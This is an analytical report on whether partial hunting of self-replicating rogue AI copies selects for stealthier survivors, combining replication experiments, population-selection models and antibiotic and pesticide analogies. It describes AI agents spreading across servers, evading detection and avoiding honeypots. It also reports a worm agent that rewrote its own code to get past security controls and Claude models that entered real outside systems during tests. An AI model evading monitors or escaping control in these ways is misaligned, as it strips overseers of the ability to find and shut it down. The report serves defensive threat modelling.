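# Whether sustained hunting of rogue AI leaves behind stealthier and more capable copies

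## The question, and how far AI self-replication has come

A rogue AI is an AI agent running and acting outside the control of any developer or operator entitled to direct it. Safety researchers have long worried that such an agent might copy itself from machine to machine, and the obvious response is to hunt down the copies and switch them off. This report examines whether hunting that never eliminates every copy could leave behind stealthier and more capable ones, much as antibiotics and pesticides have left behind resistant bacteria and insects.

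Suppose a thousand copies of one AI agent are running on servers without the owners' knowledge. Some are noisy, probing every nearby machine, running the processors at full load all day and moving huge files at odd hours. Others are quieter and do similar work in short bursts. Security teams find copies by following up alerts, so they remove the noisy ones first, and they never find every copy. The quiet ones keep copying themselves. After a few months, most of the copies still running are quiet, without anyone having planned it or any copy having to learn.

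The story packs together three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Removal favours evasive variants, meaning copies with a heritable trait that lowers their chance of being found or removed. This fails if the hunters catch copies for reasons that have nothing to do with behaviour, for instance by seizing every machine at one hosting company.
2. Copies pass the favoured traits on. A copy that survived because it happened to land on an unmonitored server has nothing to hand down.
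3. The survivors are also more capable: better at breaking in, earning money or planning. Nothing in the story so far supports this, since a copy can be hard to find simply because it does very little.

The base model is the trained neural network that does the reasoning, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The scaffold is the software, instructions, tools and memory files that turn a model into an agent. A copy is one running instance of a rogue AI, with its weights or access to a model, its instructions and its stored notes. A lineage is a copy and all its descendants. In the story above, all thousand copies could have the same base model, and the noisy and quiet ones might differ by a single line of instructions.

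### Why removal might never finish

Eradication reduces a population to zero and leaves no source to restart it. Suppression means removing members indefinitely, which keeps the population low but doesn't eliminate it. The worry about stealthier survivors applies to suppression, because eradication leaves no survivors.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, set out the idea that rogue AI might be hard to eradicate in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Much of the difficulty comes from hidden compute clusters. People can buy or rent the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models in many countries, often with few checks on who is paying. A rogue population split into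 dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each in a rented rack or an ordinary office, might draw too little power at any one site to stand out, and finding one cell would not necessarily lead investigators to the next. These claims about detection are inference, because nobody has yet had to search for such a cluster.

The more the copies work, earn and buy, the more traces they leave, and governments could probably restrict purchases of computing power more effectively than they can restrict online crime. But these are stronger reasons to expect a small population of copies than to expect none.

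Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make eradication harder still. Even if every running copy disappeared, the base model would remain on public websites and private disks. But a copy restarted from a clean download would lack any instructions and notes the old lineages had built up, along with any evasiveness stored there. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, already plans for something like permanent suppression. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes its advice to harden systems against replicators but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

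### What the replication tests found

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that splits autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. They judged that the five leading models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. RepliBench tested these components separately, and in 2026 several teams tested them in combination.

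Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a neighbouring server and install a complete working model and its scaffold there. A run counted as a success when the new installation answered requests. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 29 of 36 runs (81%), excluding four more in which it refused the task. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

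In the runs behind the 81% figure, Claude copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, because it cannot reach its own. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B had the best rate for a model copying itself, at 33% (16 of 48 runs, again without refusals). In one run, the researchers started it on a machine in Canada, and it spread without human intervention to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. The researchers then stopped the run, although the last copy still worked.

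The targets were easy to attack. Each had one planted flaw and no defensive layers, and kept login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find servers that are reachable, poorly secured and equipped with a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale. Palisade's public simulator, which The Decoder describes, assumes an unlimited supply of targets and so reaches 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. That figure shows how fast copying compounds under this assumption and is not a forecast.

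*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer run of generations, produced by a worm built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. A worm is malware that spreads unaided, with each infected computer infecting others. This one ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average it spread to 20.4 of the 33 machines, over as many as seven generations of copies, with a mean of 5.1.

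Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures happened because the model wrote faulty code. The worm still spread, because when one copy failed on a difficult machine, another would try it later. It also used published advisories to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended, so patching only the flaws known before then would not have been enough. Guan and colleagues argue that disabling some of the captured machines would not stop the worm either, since the remaining copies divide up the work and can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned. If that holds outside their network, partial removal would do little more than delay the worm.

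The Toronto experiment does not show how such a worm fares when someone is looking for it. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran defensive software. To avoid helping criminals, the team also gave the worm no instructions or tools for covering its tracks. Even so, the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, although nobody had told it to modify itself.

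Both projects relied on data-centre hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined for Anthropic whether models could replicate on devices such as off-brand television boxes and smart ovens instead. They concluded in October that models can't yet but might be able to within months. Models with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) or fewer could already do many of the individual steps, and one with 9 billion got a model running on eight of nine hardware types. These small models made mistakes when they had to string the steps together, but GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

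Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two experiments. In one, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. With GLM-5.2 controlling it, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the other, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), which adds that the researchers did the splitting by hand. The report also gives their estimate that two million such boxes would hold about 133,000 copies, which together would match the output of roughly 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. A very large, widely scattered population of copies could therefore still have little computing power.

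Nolan reports that in these tests, the first generation of small models completed the setup task 45% of the time, while later generations, using notes left by earlier copies, completed it up to 84% of the time. This matters more here than the headline did because it shows a lineage improving through information passed from one generation to the next. However, the task was installing software, and the ability to evade a search may not improve in the same way.

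Critics objected to the test conditions. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out on X that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also notes that the tests removed some security steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about breaking into machines. Its evidence concerns getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, and the criticisms leave that mostly unaffected.

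Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) raise a more serious objection. They say the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments do not show self-replication at all. This is consistent with the Chinese report, in which GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model of 8 billion parameters. If the reasoning came from one place, switching off that place would have ended the outbreak. Zhou and Freeman's replicator is hard to shut down because it has no central point, but in that case their own test had one.

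The other headline figures have the same weakness. Claude did its copying for Palisade over a connection that Anthropic could have cut. In the main Toronto runs, the worm's reasoning ran on a shared bank of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Self-contained copying therefore does happen, but at lower rates than those usually quoted.

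The test result most relevant to hunting is the speed of copying. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiments, and Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be much slower, with its population doubling over days. Even so, a population that doubles every three days grows about tenfold in ten days, and few households have a security team monitoring their devices. Hunters who take ten days to detect a copy would at best suppress the population.

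### Outside the laboratory

All of these agents copied themselves because someone told them to. The evidence on whether a model would do so unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted replication when put under operational pressure with access to a computing cluster. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own. Who starts the replication matters less than it seems to for whether hunting leaves stealthier survivors. A criminal has no right to direct a worm on other people's machines, so the worm is a rogue AI under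 the definition above, and removal would filter its copies in the same way whoever launched the first one.

No one has documented an AI system escaping, copying itself onto machines beyond its developer's control and continuing to run there while people tried to remove it. Four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests are among the closest real events. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, not because they had broken out. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated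 from January 2026 and was discovered only in August, while staff were assembling records for METR. Anthropic could search complete logs of its own model, whereas anyone hunting copies on strangers' machines would have far less data.

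## How selective removal changes a population

A simple mathematical model shows how far and how fast a population shifts when hunters catch clumsy copies more often than evasive ones. The model has these two kinds of copy, each with its own growth rate and removal rate.

The growth rate is the number of new copies that an average copy launches per week. The removal rate is the share of copies of that kind that hunters find and shut down per week. Both rates apply continuously, like compound interest, so a removal rate can be higher than 1. The average copy survives for 1/0.60 weeks, or about 12 days, at a removal rate of 0.60 per week, and for less than five days at 1.50. The net growth rate is the growth rate minus the removal rate. The number of copies of that kind rises when the net rate is above zero and declines when it is below.

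Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, compare additions with losses in the same way. They count an agent as a new member of the population only once it is running and can help add more agents, so they exclude weights that are copied to a disk but never run. The growth rates below also exclude failed installations.

### When evasion pays

Hiding usually slows a copy down. A copy that works in short bursts and moves its files in small pieces launches fewer copies than one that runs flat out, and the growth it gives up is the cost of evasion. Evasive copies gain share only if hiding saves them more than it costs:

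> clumsy removal rate − evasive removal rate > clumsy growth rate − evasive growth rate

Suppose clumsy copies grow at 0.50 per week and evasive ones at 0.30 because evasion slows growth. If hunters remove clumsy copies at 0.60 per week and evasive ones at 0.15, evasion reduces removal by 0.45, more than the 0.20 it takes off growth, so evasive copies gain share. Without hunting, clumsy copies gain share because they grow faster. Evasion that slows growth should therefore be rare in a population that no one has hunted. If evasion doesn't slow growth, evasive copies gain share even when their removal rate is only slightly lower.

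The speed of the shift follows from the net growth rates, which are −0.10 for clumsy copies and +0.15 for evasive ones. After t weeks, the clumsy number has changed by a factor of e^(−0.10t) and the evasive number by e^(0.15t). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a copy is evasive:

> odds after t weeks = starting odds × e^(0.25t)

The difference in net growth, 0.25, is the amount by which hiding lowers the removal rate minus the amount by which it lowers the copying rate. At that value, the odds rise by 28% a week and double every 2.8 weeks.

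Chevin (2010) shows in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that when this difference is constant, the favoured type's share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and fastest in the middle. He also criticises biologists' common practice of dividing the two growth rates instead of subtracting them. If two types grew at 1.15 and 0.90 per week, their shares would change exactly as fast as those of the copies above, even though the ratio of their growth rates is quite different. Cadotte (2026) applies the same rule to variants of AI agents in *Evolutionary AI Control*, counting in generations instead of weeks. If 10% of agents leave two successors each and the rest leave one, the faster kind makes up 18% of the next generation.

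Epidemiologists use this measure on real populations. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* uses test results from France to estimate the growth advantage of one type of the virus over another in 21-day windows. The calculation needs only the shares of the two types over time, not the total number of infections.

### From 1,000 copies to 309 and back

This example applies the rates above to 1,000 copies, ten of which are evasive. The rates are invented for illustration because nobody has measured them for rogue AI.

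| Week | Clumsy copies | Evasive copies | Total | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 543 | 25 | 568 | 4% |
| 10 | 364 | 45 | 409 | 11% |
| 17 | 181 | 128 | 309 | 41% |
| 20 | 134 | 201 | 335 | 60% |
| 25 | 81 | 425 | 506 | 84% |
| 30 | 49 | 900 | 949 | 95% |

The population falls to a low of about 309 in week 17. Evasive copies make up half of it soon after week 18, and the total returns to 1,000 around week 30.

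The total number of copies falls by more than two thirds over almost four months, so the hunt appears to be working, but the evasive copies increase more than twelvefold in the same period. The total starts to rise in week 17, even though the hunt hasn't changed and no copy has become better at hiding. By then, too few clumsy copies remain for their decline to offset the growth of the evasive ones. The original population of 1,000 was shrinking by almost 10% a week, while the final population of 1,000 doubles about every five weeks under the same removal rates.

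Biologists know this U-shaped curve well. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) describes it as the sum of two curves, one for the original type as it dies off and one for the favoured type as it spreads.

### A rising share is not a rising number

If the hunt is two and a half times as intense for both kinds, hunters remove clumsy copies at a rate of 1.50 per week and evasive ones at 0.375. The numbers of both kinds fall, but the evasive share climbs faster than before. It reaches half in week 5 and 99% by week 10, when only about five copies are left.

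In this population, 99% of surviving copies are evasive, but the population is close to extinction. Selection for evasion is stronger here than in the first example, yet the outcome is much better for the hunters. The outcome depends on whether hunters can remove evasive copies faster than those copies replace themselves. Here that requires a removal rate above 0.30 per week, which means finding the average evasive copy within about 23 days of its launch.

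They would also have to keep up the heavier hunt long after the population had stopped looking like an emergency. Under that hunt, the number of evasive copies halves only every nine weeks, so reducing ten to one takes about seven months.

### Evolutionary rescue

In these examples, some copies were already evasive before the hunt began. If none are, a shrinking population can still survive if a copy turns evasive in time and its descendants take hold. When genetic adaptation saves a declining population from extinction, Wilson, Pennings and Petrov call it evolutionary rescue, and they treat drug and pesticide resistance as examples. The chance of rescue depends on how many copies run and for how long, how often a copy turns evasive, and how often a new evasive copy founds a lasting lineage.

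A new evasive copy starts out alone, and hunters may find it before it has copied itself. At a growth rate of 0.30 and a removal rate of 0.15, the copy is twice as likely to launch another copy next as to be shut down. Let q be the chance that its whole lineage eventually dies out. With probability 1/3, hunters find the copy first and the lineage ends. With probability 2/3, it copies itself first, and then both copies' lineages have to die out, which happens with probability q². So:

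> q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the smaller one applies to a lineage that grows on average, so half of new evasive copies establish a lasting lineage. In general, the probability of establishing one is 1 minus the ratio of removal to growth. *The rate of beneficial mutations surfing on the wave* (2011) sets up the same kind of calculation for a single mutant in a spreading population.

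Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, derived a formula for the chance that new variants rescue a declining population. In the terms used here it is:

> chance of rescue = 1 − e^(−N × u × p ÷ d)

N is the starting number of copies, u the rate at which a copy turns evasive, p the chance that an evasive copy establishes a lineage, and d the weekly rate of decline. Dividing N by d gives the total number of copy-weeks before the population disappears, and a copy can turn evasive in any of them.

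Suppose hunters face 1,000 copies, all clumsy, which turn evasive at a rate of 0.0001 per copy per week. Hunting shrinks the clumsy population at a rate of 0.5 per week. It is nearly gone within 14 weeks, after a total of 2,000 copy-weeks. In that time it produces an average of 0.2 evasive variants and 0.1 lasting lineages, so the chance that an evasive lineage rescues the population is about 10%.

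Suppose the hunters instead hold the population at 300 for five years. The population is less than a third of its original size, but it accumulates 78,000 copy-weeks over that time. These produce 7.8 variants and 3.9 lasting lineages on average. The chance that at least one lineage takes hold passes 50% within the first year and reaches about 98% by the end of the fifth. At 300 copies, the population produces as many variants in less than seven weeks as it does during the entire fast kill.

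This is the formal case that suppression is riskier than a fast kill. The risk accumulates for as long as suppression lasts, and holding the population lower reduces it only in proportion. At 30 copies, the five-year risk would still be about 32%. Speed also matters when the population is being driven to extinction. If the 1,000 copies declined at 0.1 per week instead of 0.5, the chance of rescue would be 39%.

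Long suppression also makes it likely that several evasive lineages arise independently. With 3.9 such lineages expected over five years, the chance of at least two is about 90%, against less than half a percent for the fast kill. Wilson and colleagues study whether one lineage or several contribute to a rescue. The number of lineages matters to hunters because a detection method that works on one may not work on another that hides differently.

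The original biological result is more encouraging for hunters than the five-year figure. Orr and Unckless concluded that populations facing a sudden, severe change will often go extinct unless they are very large or decline slowly. In one of their examples, a population of 10,000 with a mutation rate of one in a million had a 3.9% chance of being rescued by new mutations when it shrank by 1% per generation. Doubling the rate of decline cut the chance to 1.0%, because mutations had less time to arise and mutants multiplied more slowly.

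### Evasive copies that were there already

The 10% figure for the fast kill depends heavily on starting with no evasive copies. In their 2014 paper, Orr and Unckless found that rescue is more likely to come from existing variants than from new ones when the existing variants' initial frequency exceeds u divided by d. In the fast-kill example that threshold is 0.0002, or a fifth of a copy in a population of 1,000. A single evasive copy at the outset would raise the chance of rescue from about 10% to 55%, and ten would raise it to 99.9%. With ten already present, removing clumsy copies faster does almost nothing to prevent rescue, so hunters have to get better at finding the evasive ones.

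The number of evasive copies present before hunting starts depends on how much evasion slows growth. If evasive variants arise at a rate of 0.0001 per week and their growth rate is lower by 0.20 per week, an unhunted population settles at about 0.5 evasive copies per thousand. That is still more than the 0.2 variants the fast kill would generate on its own. Evasive copies could be far more common if evasion didn't slow growth. In the example with 10,000 individuals, Orr and Unckless put the chance of rescue at 10.5% from existing variants that had not previously affected growth, compared with 3.9% from new mutations.

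Population size has a less predictable effect when a variant puts copies at a disadvantage before the hunt begins. *Surviving environmental change* extends the same model to include chance fluctuations in how common such a variant was before the change. Under some conditions, larger populations are then more likely to go extinct. The rule that more copies mean more risk therefore holds best for variants that arise during the hunt.

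A population rescued by a new variant also falls lower and rebounds later than one rescued by an existing variant, because the new variant takes time to appear. Even an existing variant produces a deeper trough if it starts from a single copy rather than the ten in the first example. Lineages that survive from a single copy tend to have multiplied quickly by luck in their first weeks. When half of lineages survive, the survivors grow on average as though they had started from two copies. At the removal rates of the first example, the total then bottoms out at about 163 in week 23.

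### Where the assumptions fail

These results all assume constant rates, fixed types that descendants inherit (apart from rare random switches), no learning, and no supply of copies from outside. Rogue AI could violate every one of these assumptions, which in some cases would help the hunters.

Constant growth rates imply that copies never compete with each other. If servers with suitable GPUs are scarce, however, removing clumsy copies frees machines that evasive ones can use. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) analyses this problem for infections and cancers. It compares aggressive treatment, which removes all drug-sensitive cells as fast as possible, with containment, which keeps as many of them alive as the patient can tolerate. Sensitive cells are harmful because they produce resistant mutants, but they also help by competing with the resistant cells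 already there.

Whether sensitive cells slow resistance down or speed it up depends on how many resistant cells there are. If resistance carries no disadvantage, the two effects cancel when the resistant population equals ε(1 − δB)/δ, where ε is the chance that a new sensitive cell becomes resistant, δ is the strength of competition, and B is the total population that doctors maintain. Sensitive cells slow resistance when the resistant population is above this level and speed it up when it is below. Containment more than doubled the time to treatment failure in some cases and made a bad prognosis worse in others.

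This is a serious objection to preferring a fast kill, but it applies only when competition is strong. Hansen and Read (2020), in *Cancer therapy*, found that containment fails sooner than aggressive treatment if competition is negligible and mutation is likely. Bacevic, Noble and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, bred colorectal cancer cells that resisted a drug and grew more slowly without it. A low dose controlled the cancer better than a high one in three-dimensional clumps of cells, but not in flat layers, where they crowded each other less.

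Copies on servers at unrelated companies may be more like the flat layer. They could still compete for machines, since Palisade's researchers thought finding suitable ones would be the main bottleneck for a self-replicating agent. But containment would require defenders to leave known rogue copies running on other people's computers, and they would need good evidence of competition to justify doing so.

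Copies might also help each other. In the model by Crawley and Tanaka, collaborating agents become more likely to gain access to new machines as their number grows, so there is a critical population size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. In their illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks, while a group of more than about 463 of the same agents grows. They call the model a toy and do not know whether real agents are near such a threshold. If one exists, hunters would not need to find every copy, because a population below the threshold would decline without further effort. The model assumes that each agent faces the same risk of removal at any population size, though Crawley and Tanaka note that larger populations might be easier to detect.

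Hunting effort can also vary over time. *Adapt or perish* (2020) models a gradually deteriorating environment and finds that a population needs a higher mutation rate for rescue when conditions worsen faster. A hunt that intensifies slowly would therefore give copies more time to produce an evasive variant. *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment* models harsh conditions that come and go, and finds that new mutations contribute to rescue only if each period is shorter than the time the population can survive in harsh conditions. Easing off early is dangerous even without new variants. If hunters return to their original removal rates after ten weeks of the heavier campaign, the five remaining evasive copies have about a 97% chance of founding at least one lasting lineage.

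Evasion might not pass reliably from one copy to the next, for instance if copies overwrite the notes that make them cautious. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* examines traits that descendants inherit only some of the time, and finds that the outcome depends mainly on how many individuals have the protective form of the trait when conditions change. In the first example above, evasive copies have a net growth rate of 0.15 per week. If they reverted to clumsiness at a higher rate than that, their numbers would fall and the population would not rebound.

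Learning works in the opposite direction. In the model, a copy becomes evasive only by a rare accident, but an agent that works out why other copies disappeared could change its behaviour on purpose. The Price equation separates this kind of change from selection. Even without a model of learning, the rescue formula shows how much depends on u, the rate at which copies become evasive. Raising u from 0.0001 to 0.001 per week raises the chance of rescue under a fast kill from 10% to 63%, and at 0.01 rescue is practically certain. A fast kill is much better than suppression only if evasive variants are rare, and no one knows how rare they would be.

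Finally, new copies may arrive from outside, for instance if criminals keep launching them from an open-weight model. Cadotte shows that a population of unauthorised agents can grow without limit even if each agent leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as an expanding outside population keeps supplying more. If the supply is steady, the population settles at a fixed level. For example, if 20 clumsy copies arrive each week and hunters shrink the population at a proportional rate of 0.5 per week, about 40 copies will be running at any time. The same removal rate would eliminate a closed population in 14 weeks, but here it only limits the number of copies. Over five years, a population of 40 has a 40% chance of producing a lasting evasive lineage.

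## What antibiotics and pesticides selected for

Doctors and pest controllers have spent decades killing bacteria and insects that they could not eradicate, and biologists have repeated the process in laboratories, where they can count the survivors. The bacteria and insects survived in three main ways. Resistant bacteria keep growing while the drug is present. Tolerant bacteria stop growing until the drug is gone. Insects with an aversion to the poison never eat it. The rogue AI equivalents would be a copy that keeps running after hunters use a shutdown method that once worked, a copy that sits idle during a search, and a copy that stays away from monitored machines.

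### Resistance that came before the attack

When a virus attacks a dense culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. It often turns cloudy again later with bacteria that the virus cannot infect. Biologists in the early 1940s disagreed about where these bacteria came from. Some thought contact with the virus made a few cells immune. Others thought a few cells had been immune all along and the virus killed the rest. The model of selective removal matches the second view, because in it hunters remove some variants and leave others, but the variants arise for other reasons.

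Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, settled the matter for one strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In one experiment, they started 87 small cultures with 50 to 500 cells each and let each culture grow to about 240 million cells. They then spread each whole culture on a plate covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew.

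If contact with the virus causes immunity, every cell has the same tiny chance of surviving, and the 87 counts should cluster around their average. If mutations during growth cause immunity, each count depends heavily on when the mutations happen, because a mutant's descendants are immune too. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, give the example of a culture that doubles ten times. A mutation in the first doubling can leave up to 1,024 resistant cells at the end, while one after the eighth leaves four.

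| Resistant cells in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–10 | 17 |
| 11–100 | 18 |
| 101–500 | 6 |

The cultures averaged 28.6 resistant cells. If every cell had had the same chance of being resistant, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) would also have been about 28.6, but it was 6,431. Fewer than one culture in a trillion would then have had no resistant cells, yet a third had none. Repeated samples from a single culture did not vary this much, so the counting method did not cause the variation.

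Luria and Delbrück also used the share of cultures without resistant cells to estimate the mutation rate. If mutations occur at random, the share of cultures with none is e^(−m), where m is the average number of mutations per culture. A share of one third gives an m of about 1.1, from which they calculated a rate of about three mutations per billion cells per generation.

Such a low rate is enough for bacteria because a fifth of a millilitre can hold 240 million of them. If a thousand copies of a rogue AI varied as rarely, they would need about 300,000 generations to produce one evasive variant. The comparison with bacteria therefore holds only if copies vary far more often than bacteria mutate, as they do in the earlier examples, which used invented rates.

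Two rogue populations of the same size and age could also contain very different numbers of evasive copies when a hunt begins, if a copy in one of them happened to turn evasive early on. An average of 0.5 evasive copies per thousand could mean that most populations have none and a very few have dozens.

Not all bacteria follow the 1943 pattern. About half carry CRISPR-Cas, a defence that stores pieces of a virus's DNA and uses them to recognise that virus later. Greenspan and Kukan point out that the 1943 strain happened to lack a working version, and that the results would have been less clear-cut if it had one. A cell that gains immunity through CRISPR-Cas gets it from contact with the virus, and its descendants inherit it.

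### Resistance in steps

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed bacteria as they evolved resistance to antibiotics. They divided a dish measuring 120 by 60 centimetres into bands. The outermost bands contained no drug, and the bands further in contained the antibiotic trimethoprim at 3, 30, 300 and finally 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing. A layer of soft jelly on top let the bacteria swim.

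The bacteria spread from the edges until the first band with the drug stopped them. Eventually a mutant crossed into that band, and its descendants spread until the next band stopped them. After ten days the bacteria had overrun the strongest band, and samples from it withstood 10,000 times the original dose. With ciprofloxacin, at up to 20,000 times the ordinary dose, the bacteria took 12 days to reach the strongest band, and their resistance rose 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports that *E. coli* also reached the strongest of five ampicillin bands within nine days.

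Baym and colleagues then tested whether the bacteria needed the intermediate bands. When the drug-free band lay directly beside the strongest one, no lineage adapted to the top dose of either drug. A single moderate band in between allowed the bacteria to cross, although too strong a dose in that band slowed them down. Partly resistant mutants multiplied in the moderate band until there were enough for further mutations to arise.

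The internet already has something like these intermediate bands. Some companies watch their servers closely, others hardly watch them at all, and many fall in between. A copy that is slightly harder to detect could survive on slightly better-defended machines, and its descendants could vary further there. The parallel holds only if evasion comes in degrees, as antibiotic resistance does. If hiding from a good security team took several changes at once, and none of them helped alone, the intermediate machines would do little to help copies evolve that ability.

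### Dormancy matched to the attack

Ampicillin kills bacteria as they grow, so a cell that isn't growing survives it. Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations*, exposed *E. coli* to the drug at the high concentrations doctors use. The bacteria spent three, five or eight hours in the drug and the rest of a 23-hour cycle in fresh food, and the researchers repeated the cycle at least eight to ten times, according to Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz (2021), in *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations*. Yong (2014), in *Sleeping Through the Blitz*, reports that about one cell in 1,000 survived at first, and about one in ten after ten cycles.

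Once the evolved bacteria started growing, the drug killed them as readily as it had killed their ancestors. Only their lag time, the wait before a cell begins to grow in fresh food, had changed. Yong gives average lags of 3.5 hours in cultures exposed to the drug for three hours, 5.1 hours in those exposed for five, and ten hours in those exposed for eight.

Cells that woke too early met the drug and died, and cells that woke long after it had gone were outnumbered by relatives that had started growing sooner. This selection could match the cells' lag to the length of the treatment without any cell measuring it. But some cells waited much longer than necessary, as Camacho Mateu and colleagues note, and their model reproduces this if cells with longer lags have more varied offspring. Hunters who always searched for the same length of time would put similar pressure on how long copies stay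 idle. The copies might then appear to have worked out the schedule even if none had.

Dormancy also protected the bacteria against norfloxacin, an antibiotic from a different class that they had not encountered in the experiment. And it can help resistance evolve. In *Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*, Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017) gave 14 cultures a lower daily dose of ampicillin. Most cells had a longer lag after three or four cycles. Resistance rose after 7 to 17 cycles, and in 11 of the 14 cultures it reached at least seven times the original level. Sequencing showed that the first resistant clones to take over each also carried a mutation of the kind that causes tolerance.

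Tolerance came first partly because mutations in several genes can lengthen the lag, whereas high ampicillin resistance came mostly from changes in one short stretch of DNA. The first resistance mutation gave only partial protection, so the drug usually killed the cells that carried it. If those cells were also slow to wake, more of them lived long enough to multiply. Levin-Reisman and colleagues calculated that without tolerance, these mutations would have taken more than 100 cycles to become established.

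A rogue copy that hides by doing very little could matter for the same reason. It is no threat while idle, but its lineage survives until a more useful change appears. Hunters could easily overlook it, just as hospital laboratories miss tolerance because they routinely measure the dose that stops bacteria from growing.

Some antibiotics still kill dormant cells, as *Modulating the evolutionary trajectory of tolerance using antibiotics with different metabolic dependencies* explains. The equivalent for rogue AI might be searching disks for model weights, because an idle copy that stores its own model still takes up many gigabytes. Such a search would miss a copy that reaches its model over a network.

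### Avoiding the bait

Since the mid-1980s, pest controllers have increasingly used baits against the German cockroach that mix an insecticide with sugar, typically glucose and fructose. Within several years, some populations had stopped eating baits that contained glucose. *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior in Cockroaches* (Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal, 2013) traced the change to the insects' mouthparts. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose stimulates the nerve cells that detect sugar. In glucose-averse cockroaches, it also stimulates the cells that detect bitter substances such as caffeine, and this weakens the sugar signal. The researchers found glucose-averse cockroaches in 7 of 19 populations collected in the field.

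The aversion is heritable. Entomologists crossed averse cockroaches with ordinary ones, then bred the descendants back to ordinary ones for eight generations. On average, this leaves about 0.2% of the averse strain's genome, not counting the region around the gene responsible. The resulting line still rejected glucose.

This aversion is to the glucose in the bait, and it does not protect a cockroach that swallows the insecticide. Averse cockroaches still accept fructose as readily as ordinary ones do, so a bait without glucose should get around the aversion. Changing the sugar would not help against an aversion to the insecticide itself, which was a major reason that baits containing chlorpyrifos became less effective, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*.

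Security teams also use a kind of bait, called honeypots, which are decoy machines that look valuable and raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. If hunters caught most rogue copies this way, the survivors would tend to be copies that avoid whatever the decoys have in common, even a feature as incidental as the sugar in the bait. Hunters could respond by varying the decoys, but only if they noticed that copies had started to avoid them.

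### Mosquitoes and bed nets

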